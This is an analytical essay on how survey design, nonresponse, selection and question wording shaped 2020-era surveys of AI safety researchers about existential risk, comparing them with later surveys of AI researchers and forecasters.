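The share of people who worked at MIRI differed greatly between the surveys. According to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, 17 of Bensinger's roughly 117 recipients worked there (15%), as did 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%). In Clarke's survey, it was 1 of 43 (2%). McAleese's total, assuming 28% growth a year, implies that the whole field had about 220 people in 2020, and 17 people would be about 8% of that. On that rough estimate, MIRI was overrepresented by a factor of about two on Bensinger's list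 and underrepresented among Clarke's respondents.

The organisations named on the two lists were nearly all in the United States, Britain or Canada. Research labelled "AI safety" is more widely spread. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a group that tracks scientific publications, counts about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. American authors contributed to 40% of them, European authors to 19% and Chinese authors to 12%. Among the most cited tenth, 20% had Chinese authors. The count excludes articles without an English title or abstract, so it may understate China's share.

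The universities that published most were also largely absent. ETO's *AI safety* ranks Carnegie Mellon first for 2019 to 2024, followed by Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT and Stanford. Neither survey named any of these five. Berkeley, home of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, came sixth.

The clusters of research that ETO highlights include data poisoning, gender bias and algorithmic fairness, and many of the authors may have had no view on takeoff to report, so the surveys didn't necessarily miss most of the field's opinions about catastrophe. But some academic groups are missing from both surveys' lists even though they existed in 2020 and are on McAleese's list of organisations concerned with existential risk. They include the Stanford Center for AI Safety and Scott Niekum's group at the University of Massachusetts.

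### How many separate opinions?

Many respondents shared employers and funders and read the same few authors. McAleese cites a figure of about 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists in 2021, of whom 450 worked on AI safety. The 450 must include part-time workers or people in supporting roles, because it is more than his estimate for the whole field a year later. It still suggests that a large part of the field belonged to one social movement.

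This matters if you want to use the answers as evidence of how dangerous AI is. Suppose that *n* people's estimates are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then about as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between respondents is only 0.1, Clarke's 75 respondents provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and Bensinger's 44 provide about as much as eight. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if it is near 0.1, the larger survey is hardly more informative about the risk than the smaller one.

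If you only want to know what researchers believed, it doesn't matter where they got their beliefs, since someone who took a probability from a colleague still holds it. But when colleagues share opinions, missing a whole organisation is worse, because the respondents are less likely to include anyone with the same views as its staff.

### The people who didn't reply

The response rates were 56% for Clarke's survey and 38% for Bensinger's. Both are fairly high compared with the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys, which AI Impacts cites in the *FAQ* on its own surveys of AI researchers. But a high rate doesn't rule out *nonresponse bias*, the error caused when people who answer have different views from people who don't.

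Suppose that 40% of the respondents to Clarke's survey, or 30 of 75, held some view. The other 60 people on the list could all have rejected it or all have shared it, so the proportion of the 135 who held it could be anything from 22% (30/135) to 67% (90/135). The same calculation for Bensinger's survey, with 44 replies from 117 people, gives 15% to 77%.

Medians are even less certain. The median of 135 answers is the 68th lowest. If the 60 missing answers were all lower than the 75 received, the overall median would be the 8th lowest reply. If they were all higher, it would be the 68th lowest reply. For "Superintelligence", the range between those two replies covers at least 5% to 20%, the middle half of the replies.

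Even these limits assume that all 75 respondents answered the question. If eight or more skipped a scenario because it was unfamiliar, fewer than half of the 135 gave an estimate, and the median for all 135 could be any value.

For all of Bensinger's results, the replies set no limit on what the median would have been if everyone had answered. The 73 people who didn't reply outnumbered the 44 who did, so the median would have been 0% if those 73 had all answered 0%, and 100% if they had all answered 100%. His total of 117 people is approximate, but the replies would set a limit only if the true total were 87 or lower.

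Such extreme cases are very unlikely. For the true figure to be 22% in Clarke's survey, everyone who held the view must have replied, along with only 43% of everyone else. It is more realistic to ask what happens if one side was somewhat keener to reply:

true odds of holding the view = odds among replies / how many times likelier holders were to reply

If 40% of respondents express a view, the odds are 2 to 3. If people who held it were twice as likely to reply as people who didn't, the true odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. If they were half as likely, the true odds are 4 to 3, or 57%. These results don't depend on the response rate, so they are the same for both surveys. A higher response rate limits how large the bias can be, but it doesn't correct a moderate bias.

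People sometimes decline surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a later AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. A tiny informal poll mentioned by AI Impacts suggested that such reasons might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, an estimate AI Impacts thought was probably too high.

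The table shows the effect of each assumption. The 10% rows show the case where a tenth of the nonrespondents chose not to reply because of their opinion and all of that tenth are on the same side, while the other nonrespondents resemble the people who replied.

| Assumption | Clarke's survey | Bensinger's survey |
|---|---|---|
| No nonrespondent holds the view | 22% | 15% |
| Holders were twice as likely to reply | 25% | 25% |
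| 10% stayed away, and none of them hold it | 38% | 38% |
| No difference | 40% | 40% |
| 10% stayed away, and all of them hold it | 43% | 44% |
| Holders were half as likely to reply | 57% | 57% |
| Every nonrespondent holds the view | 67% | 77% |

The direction of any bias is unclear. Bensinger's survey was titled "Existential risk from AI", which may have attracted people who were worried about that risk. It was also very short, and he thought this might have drawn in busier or less interested people than Clarke's longer survey did.

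### Checks that could narrow the range

One common check is to compare people who reply early with people who reply late, on the theory that someone who almost didn't answer resembles someone who never did. Bensinger instead compared response rates between people who received his survey on 3 or 4 May and people who received it between 15 and 17 May. Counting only those who named an employer, the rates were nearly the same, at about 30% and 28%. Having less time apparently didn't deter people from responding, but the comparison doesn't show whether late repliers had different opinions. Others can't check this because he published the answers in random order.

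He also compared MIRI's share of the invitations (15%) with its share of the replies (19%), a difference of about one person. The mean answer to his misalignment question was 40% across all respondents. It falls to about 35% if the answers are weighted so that MIRI counts for 15%, and to 32% if MIRI counts for 8%, its rough share of the field. The drop is partly because the weighted figures leave out the 17 people who named no employer. Weighting also can't correct the result if pessimists were more likely to reply than their colleagues in the same organisation.

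Clarke and colleagues did not publish a comparison of respondents with nonrespondents. They had promised that only the three of them would see the raw answers, and Clarke later found this frustrating because they would have liked help with the analysis.

Following up some of the people who didn't reply would have been the most useful check. If ten of Clarke's 60 nonrespondents, chosen at random, had agreed to answer and four of them held the view in the example, the plausible range for everyone invited would have shrunk from 22–67% to roughly 28–55%. This would have taken ten phone calls, about as many as Clarke and colleagues made to test their questions.

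AI Impacts did more to limit nonresponse bias in its 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid respondents and sent many reminders. They also looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't replied and found, for example, that women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee. It would be harder to conceal a survey's specific topic from AI safety researchers, who would recognise the organisers and guess the subject of almost any survey they sent.

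### Who goes into AI safety?

Even if everyone in the field had replied, their answers might not show what a well-informed person would conclude about AI. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe have more reason than others to join the field and stay in it.

This can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 people look into the subject and 100 of them decide that the risk is serious. Twenty of those 100 go into AI safety, as do nine of the other 900, perhaps because they find the problems interesting. Then 69% of the field is worried, compared with 10% of the people who looked into the subject. If five of the nine later get bored and leave, the figure rises to 83%.

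Astral Codex Ten points out that earlier surveys of AI experts had a related problem, because people with little patience for speculation might have thought the subject was stupid and thrown the survey away. Most such people would not have been on Clarke's or Bensinger's list in the first place. Bensinger's list included some former researchers, but neither Clarke nor Bensinger set out to find people who had lost faith in the field and left it.

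The numbers would be the same if the worried people were right. The 100 people in the example may be the ones who understood the arguments best. Doctors who specialise in a disease probably think it more important than other doctors do, partly because of who chooses the specialty and partly because they have seen what the disease does. A survey of specialists can't show how much of their concern comes from each cause.

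Standards of evidence may also affect who enters the field. A contributor to the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that many machine-learning researchers don't treat literal extinction as a possible outcome, because the case for it is harder to make to people with more conservative standards. These researchers might give a probability if surveyed, but that wouldn't show they had a stable belief. If people with these standards rarely go into AI safety, the field's estimates partly reflect a view about what counts as a good argument, and learning more about AI wouldn't necessarily change that view.

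In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, Aird gave 4% as his own answer to the research question and predicted that the respondents' mean would be 14%, although he expected them to know much more about the subject than he did. He admitted that this felt a bit weird. He explained that he thought MIRI would have too much influence on the result, and that he also gave some weight to the views of people who didn't specialise in long-term AI research.

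One way to test for selection is to ask other groups similar questions. A social scientist who commented on Clarke's survey asked whether anyone had done this with AI researchers, technology experts and voters. But other groups are selected too. People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in building it, so selection could make AI researchers too optimistic, just as it could make safety researchers too pessimistic.

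AI Impacts instead compared respondents within its 2023 survey. Those who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as other respondents. This is good evidence that enthusiasts weren't responsible for that median. It is less informative about safety researchers, all of whom have thought about the subject a great deal. People also often choose round numbers like 5%, which can hide moderate differences.

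A better test would be to ask people what they believe before they study AI risk and again some years later, including those who chose other careers. If most became more worried as they learned more, whatever career they chose, selection would be a poor explanation for the field's pessimism. Clarke and colleagues came closest to this when they asked respondents how their views had changed since their first year, but they reported the answers only for the "Superintelligence" scenario, and all the respondents had stayed in the field.

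## How much did the wording shape the answers?

Even if everyone in the field had replied to both surveys, the results would depend on how Clarke et al. and Bensinger phrased their questions. Some wordings push most people's answers in the same direction, which makes the average wrong. Others push different people's answers in different directions, so researchers who agree seem to disagree.

### Assuming a catastrophe you don't expect

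The scenario survey asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then to say how it had happened. People find conditional questions like this hard even when the subject is simple. Fox and Levav asked people how likely it was that Ames was the strongest of three job candidates, given that Ames was stronger than Clark and nothing else distinguished the three. People tend to cross out Clark, count the two candidates left and answer one half. The right answer is two thirds, because Ames beats Clark in three of the six equally likely rankings and comes top in two of those three.

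A respondent who treated the survey this way would cross out "no catastrophe" and divide 100% among the remaining scenarios. They should also account for some kinds of world being more dangerous than others. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, and thinks it four times as dangerous as a gradual one, should attribute 63% of catastrophes to it. A colleague with the same beliefs might instead picture a disaster in the kind of world they expect, and attribute it to a gradual takeoff. Respondents who took this shortcut would have underrated any scenario they thought unlikely but very dangerous. In 2020 that probably lowered the figure for "Superintelligence" more than any other.

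Assuming that a catastrophe happens also magnifies small differences in probability. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 1% likely and gives "Superintelligence" half of that, or 0.5%, would answer 50%. If they had given it 0.2% and left the other scenarios unchanged, they would have answered 29%. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.2% chance, so the optimists' answers are probably noisier than the pessimists', though there is no reason to expect them to be too high or too low.

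Each description also combines several claims. The "Superintelligence" scenario requires a single system that becomes powerful quickly, has hostile goals, can dominate the world completely and leaves a future with very little of value. Suppose two researchers think that 40% of catastrophes would start with a single system quickly becoming powerful, and that each of the other three details is 80% likely if the ones before it are true. One reads the description loosely and answers 40%, while the other counts only catastrophes that match every detail and answers 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%. A strict reading can only lower the figure for a scenario, and the probability it removes has to go to another answer, most naturally "other".

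One of the survey's questions failed visibly. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes a question meant to find out which arguments had motivated researchers to enter the field, by sorting the arguments into "general" and "specific". Some respondents rejected the distinction and others didn't understand it, so Clarke and colleagues drew no clear conclusions from the answers. Respondents could more easily answer the scenario questions without noticing that anything was wrong.

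### A sixth each

A list of options can change people's answers even if they understand every item on it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978 about why cars don't start. College students saw a "fault tree", a diagram of possible causes. The full version had branches for six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and one for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. Two other groups saw versions that left out three of the six causes and included a note that the categories probably didn't cover everything.

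Students who saw the full tree of reasons a car might not start gave 7.8% to "other" and a combined 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those three causes were left out, "other" should have risen to 46.8%. It rose only to about 15%, while the share given to the three remaining causes rose from 53% to about 85%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students.

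Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report in *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) that splitting a branch of a fault tree in two made the kind of problem it covered seem more important.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen gave a general explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They found that people's probabilities are biased towards an even split over whatever options they see, which they called *partition dependence*. They suggested that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they actually believe. A simple version of this is:

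stated probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × belief

Here *n* is the number of options and *w* is the weight the person gives to the even split. At *w* = 0 they report their real belief, and at *w* = 1 they ignore it.

The phrasing of a single question can have the same effect without any list. If you ask people whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, they think of two possibilities, yes and no. If you ask which day will be the hottest, they think of seven, and Sunday seems less likely. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported this in 2003. Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), with 603 Americans recruited online. They found the effect in three, but it was weaker than in the original. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications,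 lists the outcome as mixed.

The scenario survey had six options, so a respondent with no idea would give each about 17%. The table shows what the formula predicts for "Superintelligence" if the survey had divided the possibilities differently. One column is for someone with no idea, and the other is for someone whose real belief is 30% but who leans halfway towards an even split (*w* = 0.5).

| Options on the list | No idea | Believes 30% |
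|---|---|---|
| Two: "Superintelligence" or anything else | 50% | 40% |
| Four: Christiano's two stories merged, and war merged with misuse | 25% | 28% |
| Six: the list in the survey | 17% | 23% |
| Eight: "Superintelligence" split by whether a company, a government or someone else built the system (total for all three) | 38% | 34% |
| Eleven: five of the respondents' own "other" ideas listed separately, plus a smaller "other" | 9% | 20% |

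The same belief could produce anything from 20% to 40%, depending only on the list.

### Do the published answers look like this?

The averages look very much like an even split among the six options. The means for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, within two points of a sixth. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems take control, which is also what an even split would produce.

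The individual answers don't fit, however. Under the formula, someone who leans on an even split must give each of six options at least *w*/6, even one they think is impossible. But 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so their *w* was at most 0.3. (This assumes that the 77% doesn't count skipped scenarios as zeros.) For the people who gave a scenario 70% or more, *w* was at most 0.36, even if they were privately certain of it.

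Even with a *w* of 0.3, someone who believed 60% would say 47%, and someone who believed 0% would say 5%. Everyone's answers would move towards a sixth, so researchers would disagree more than the survey suggests. The average distance from the mean for "Superintelligence" was 13 points, and correcting for this effect would make it about 19. The mean would hardly change, going from 16% to 15.7%, because it was already close to a sixth.

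The figure for "other" is more doubtful. In the car experiments, people assigned far too little probability to causes the diagram left out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, attributed this partly to people not thinking of the missing causes and partly to ambiguous categories, which let people file a missing cause under a remaining category. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were somewhat less biased, but they still didn't fully correct for the missing causes.

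AI safety researchers in 2020 probably underestimated "other", although it already had the highest median. In the car experiment, "other" got only about a third of the probability it should have, and the researchers had less to go on than mechanics, who can remember the cars they have repaired. Strict readings of the named scenarios would have had the opposite effect, by moving probability to "other", and a few respondents did use it for variations on a named scenario. But many respondents would have to have read the scenarios strictly to offset an error as large as the one in the car experiment.

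Respondents may also have rated "Superintelligence" as more likely because it was famous. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely whatever the evidence. They cite the scientists who warned the public in the 1970s about hypothetical risks from recombinant DNA and regretted it when the speculation became excessive. Researchers had discussed "Superintelligence" for longer than any other scenario on the list. This familiarity would raise its figure, but most people would give a lower figure if they pictured a disaster only in the world they expected. Nobody measured either effect, so it's unclear whether the answers for a sudden takeover are too high or too low overall.

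### How bad is "drastically less"?

Bensinger's questions did not list scenarios, but the answers still depended heavily on how respondents read a few phrases. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One reader wondered whether this meant losing a large fraction of the possible value or a large absolute amount. The difference is enormous if people might one day settle other galaxies. Bensinger pointed out that every day of delay may put hundreds of thousands of stars permanently out of reach, so in absolute terms almost any mistake is a disaster. He had meant a large fraction, and thought the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", made that clear.

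Bensinger hadn't said how large a loss would count as an existential catastrophe. In the discussion afterwards, he said he would count the loss of 10% of all reachable galaxies. Another commenter quoted Ord, who says that in an existential catastrophe most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger accepted that his threshold was unusual and said it was perhaps a good thing he had left it out.

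Suppose two researchers share this forecast:

- There is a 60% chance that the future goes about as well as it could.
- There is a 25% chance that it loses 30% of its potential value.
- There is a 15% chance that it loses nearly everything.

The answer is 40% with Bensinger's threshold and 15% with Ord's. The reader had suggested asking for the expected fraction of value lost, which would be 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.15, or 22.5%.

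Bensinger thought the threshold rarely matters, because a failure with AGI would almost always destroy 98% or more of the future's value. This is reasonable for someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations, but less convincing for people who worry about Christiano's first story, in which humanity loses some of its influence over the future and might keep the rest. The ambiguity therefore most affects people who expect partial failures, and they are more likely to be gradualists. One respondent who answered 20% to both questions didn't know whether to count a future that is great but could have been far better, so they compromised between including and excluding it.

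### Not enough research for what?

The research question is also hard to answer for someone who thinks no amount of research would have been enough. Someone certain alignment is impossible should answer 0%, even if they expect everyone to die, because Bensinger's hypothetical research programme would achieve nothing. A less careful reader with the same belief might take "not enough research" to mean only that the problem was never solved, and answer 100%.

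Most people's beliefs are less extreme, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI at 50%. They think much more research would remove 20 points of this, only a programme as large as Bensinger's would remove another 15, and nothing would remove the last 15. The answer Bensinger wanted is 35%, the sum of the first two reductions. One respondent wrote that they had imagined only a world where alignment research was going "much better", not an ideal effort. That reading gives 20% in this example. Ignoring the comparison altogether gives 50%.

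The misalignment question didn't specify what to compare the expected future with. A respondent who answered 60% and 80% asked whether to compare it with a future in which AI systems do what people want, or with one in which humanity makes a serious effort to achieve that. They chose the first. If a serious effort might fail, the second comparison gives a lower number.

People also disagreed about what it means for AI to do what its deployers "wanted/intended". One respondent asked whether this referred to people's present values or the values they would have after reflection. If an AI gave people exactly what they asked for and they later regretted it, that would count as a failure only under the second interpretation.

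Some respondents to Bensinger's survey said how much their answers would have changed if they had interpreted the question differently. This is the best available evidence of how much the wording mattered in that survey, because it compares the same person's answers under different interpretations.

| Answers (research, misalignment) | Alternative reading | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 30% | The researchers build the first AGI themselves, instead of handing a blueprint to someone who may ignore it | Research: about 30% |
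| 10%, 50% | Don't count futures that go badly only because AI never becomes advanced enough to help | Misalignment: about 15% |
| 48%, 56% | Take the words literally, so that AI disobeying someone with bad intentions could be good for the future | Misalignment: about 38% |
| 98%, 96% | Don't count deployers who don't care what happens as having had other intentions | Misalignment: about 85% |

On the misalignment question, all three alternative answers are lower, by 35, 18 and 11 points. If only these people were affected, using their alternative answers would lower the overall mean by about 1.5 points and barely change the median. The real effect could be larger, because other respondents may have chosen a generous reading without mentioning it. But the wording is unlikely to have affected everyone as much as it affected these three, since people who found the question clear had no reason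 to comment on it.

### Why one survey got 10% and the other 30%

Pessimistic respondents from MIRI can't account for much of the gap between the median of 10% for misalignment in Clarke's survey and the 30% in Bensinger's, because Bensinger's respondents who named another employer still gave a median of 26%.

Bensinger's survey let respondents write in any probability, while Clarke and colleagues offered 33 options for the overall risk, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger objected that so many small options made small answers seem normal, and that listing the smallest first might have strengthened this impression. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* defends using a list on the grounds that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves.

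Clarke's list makes it easy to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, but it is weighted toward low probabilities. About 42% of the options are below 10%, although that range covers only a tenth of the scale from 0 to 100%, and the middle option is 20%. If partition dependence applies to lists of numbers as it does to lists of scenarios, this format lowered the answers.

The phrases differed too. Clarke thought that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though they should mean nearly the same thing. He also suspected that some of his respondents took "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction, because people often don't read definitions. That would have lowered their answers further.

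Bensinger acknowledged that his job at MIRI and his public arguments about the risk might also have influenced respondents who knew about them. A respondent to the 2020 survey remembered feeling odd about giving 65% to things they expected many reputable colleagues to put at 10%. The respondent gave their honest number anyway, but others may have lowered theirs.

These differences would all make Bensinger's figure higher than Clarke's. The main difference that should have the opposite effect is that Clarke's question also covered war and misuse. So two groups with the same beliefs could well have produced different medians, although nobody knows if wording alone could explain the gap between 10% and 30%. A simple test would have been to send Clarke's question to half of the people on one list and Bensinger's to the other half.

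### Small changes and round numbers

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers about extinction in more than one way, and summarises the results of one large survey as a median of 5% to 10%, depending on the question. Scientific American quotes part of the 2023 survey's wording as "extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This wording has the opposite problem to the "Superintelligence" description, because joining two outcomes with "or" can only raise the answer. A person who says 5% may think extinction itself is very unlikely.

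Because so many people choose round numbers, a median can double from one question to another even when the wording has little effect. AI Impacts reports that in the 2023 survey, the median and the 45th percentile were both 5%. Suppose that nobody answers between 5% and 10%. If 51 people in 100 answer 5% or less, the median is 5%, and if 49 do, it is 10%, so two people changing their answers can double it. A new wording can also affect many people's answers without moving the median. To see what a wording does, you need the whole distribution of answers, preferably from people who were randomly given one version or the other.

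### When misreadings cancel out

Many of the ambiguities, such as the overlap between war and part 2 of "What failure looks like", don't obviously push answers in one direction. With enough respondents, the errors they cause roughly cancel in the average, but they still make respondents look more divided than they are.

Misreadings probably aren't the main reason the answers varied so much. If they are unrelated to what people believe, the square of the total spread is roughly the sum of the squares of the spread from misreadings and the spread from real disagreement. Suppose misreadings typically moved an answer for "Superintelligence" by 8 points up or down. The average distance from the mean was 13 points, so real disagreement would account for about √(13² − 8²), or 10 points. Leaning towards an even split hides disagreement, so the true figure could be higher.

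Random misreadings don't cancel out when the probabilities are small. Someone who believes the chance of a catastrophe is 2% can answer at most 2 points too low but easily 40 points too high. If ten people all believe 2%, and one of them answers 50% because they count any disappointing future as a catastrophe, the mean rises to 6.8% while the median stays at 2%. Among Clarke's respondents, the mean estimate of the overall risk was 23% and the median was 10%. Misreadings like this may explain some of that gap, though a few sincere pessimists would also produce it.

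## Have later surveys found the same?

Since 2021, people have surveyed AI researchers and forecasters many times, but rarely with the questions Clarke and Bensinger used. If later answers differ, people may have changed their minds, or the surveys may have asked different people or worded the question differently. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average forecast can change solely because different people are forecasting.

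### Other questions for the same field

The first large survey of the field after Bensinger's was the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in 2023 by the think tank Rethink Priorities. It was about which goals to pursue, and defined intermediate goals as those more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it had reason to think knew about AI governance and its long-term stakes. Open Philanthropy, whose staff had been invited to both earlier surveys, commissioned it. As with Clarke's survey, readers have to request the full results.

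You can't infer much about somebody's views on takeoff from their favourite goal. One person might want better security at AI companies because they expect one company to pull far ahead, and another because they expect dozens of companies to have dangerous systems for years.

In early 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 respondents, slightly more than Clarke's and Bensinger's surveys combined. The survey was an open call, so it has no response rate. In AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*, the organisers promised donations to alignment charities that work out at about $40 per response. Respondents generally didn't expect AGI within five years, but that belief is about when takeoff starts rather than how fast it goes.

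*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (10%) answered. Probably only seven of them were safety researchers, because that group's average ratings, such as 1.57 and 4.71 out of 5, are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

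Respondents rated nine statements, none of them about the speed of takeoff, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Safety researchers gave the statement that the risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. One respondent thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that build up, such as inequality and fake news. That view is close to Christiano's first story.

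Field concluded that experts fall into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Clarke had found only weak correlations and no clear camps. But Clarke's respondents divided 100% among the ways a catastrophe might happen, whereas Field asked a mostly academic sample whether there was much danger at all, so the different results don't mean that people had become more polarised. Field's groups are also quite loose. Some correlations between beliefs are as low as 0.25, which means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another.

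### Even odds of an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions about an intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 738 of the roughly 4,271 people contacted replied (17%), according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares their answers with those of 2,778 researchers in 2023, when AI Impacts drew on six conferences and journals instead of two.

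One question presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave this an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. In 2022, 33% thought it likely or very likely, up from 29% in 2016, but the share in the most confident category fell from 12% to 7%.

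The other questions were about when machines would outperform people at every task, and what would happen afterwards.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within 2 years of machines beating people at every task | 20% | 20% | 20% |
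| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years of that point | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted year for "every task" moved 13 years closer, but the median answers about what would happen afterwards didn't change. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The respondents were different people, but those from the newly added conferences and journals had similar opinions to the rest, and the questions had hardly changed. The earlier dates therefore probably show that machine-learning researchers had changed their minds about when such AI would arrive. There is no sign that they changed their minds about how fast things would move afterwards, although medians at round numbers can hide moderate changes.

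Wording had an even larger effect on the dates. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of beating people at every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. The dates for "every job" were 69 years later than those for "every task", although a job is more or less a collection of tasks. Surveys with different wording could easily differ by decades even if respondents' views hadn't changed.

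The median respondent gave a dramatic speed-up a 20% chance within two years of machines beating people at everything and an 80% chance within thirty, but nobody asked about the years in between. If the probability rises in a straight line, it reaches 50% after 16 years. If it rises fastest at the start, in proportion to the logarithm of the time, it reaches 50% after about eight. Both are much slower than Yudkowsky expected, but most of these respondents weren't safety researchers.

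The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. Some researchers may have become much more worried. However, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people in 2022, up from 1,634 in 2016, even though it had set aside some authors at the same two conferences for another survey. Many of the 2022 respondents must therefore have been new, and they may have been more pessimistic from the start.

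### Agreeing about speed but not about danger

The evaluation group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration more directly. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent general forecasting records.

Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Progress was measured in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

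The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI systems were already outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Nearly all the increase came from the superforecasters, though METR describes the two groups as converging on a higher probability.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability for every event was above 18%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

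Clarke's question about scenarios combined the likelihood of a fast takeoff with its danger. Participants in the pilot rated these separately and disagreed mostly about the danger. But some of this disagreement came from an unnoticed misunderstanding of the kind Clarke had worried about. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The pilot was also tiny. The median of eight answers depends on the middle two, and on several questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

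### Inside and outside the AI companies

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited to discuss AI that does AI research. They published the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven of the 25 were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations.

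Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth, for reasons such as limited computing power or data, so at least 11 people held both views. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. One company researcher thought the change would be gradual and complained that people talk as if nothing is happening until somebody suddenly gets it working.

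Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected to need new ideas first. Participants suggested that people at the companies see progress firsthand and discuss automating research openly, whereas a PhD student said that academics who raise it risk looking like crackpots. Participants also suggested that academics who expect automation may leave universities to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Clarke's invitation list left out OpenAI and DeepMind, so if a similar divide existed in 2020, the scenario survey would have missed one side of it.

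These interviews seem to contradict the ones AI Impacts did in 2019, when all five people seemed to expect no discontinuity, but differences in recruitment and questions could explain the whole contrast. AI Impacts looked for optimists, and Field and colleagues looked partly for people who had written about self-improving AI. Many of Field and colleagues' participants also expected continuous progress, at least until AI could do research by itself.

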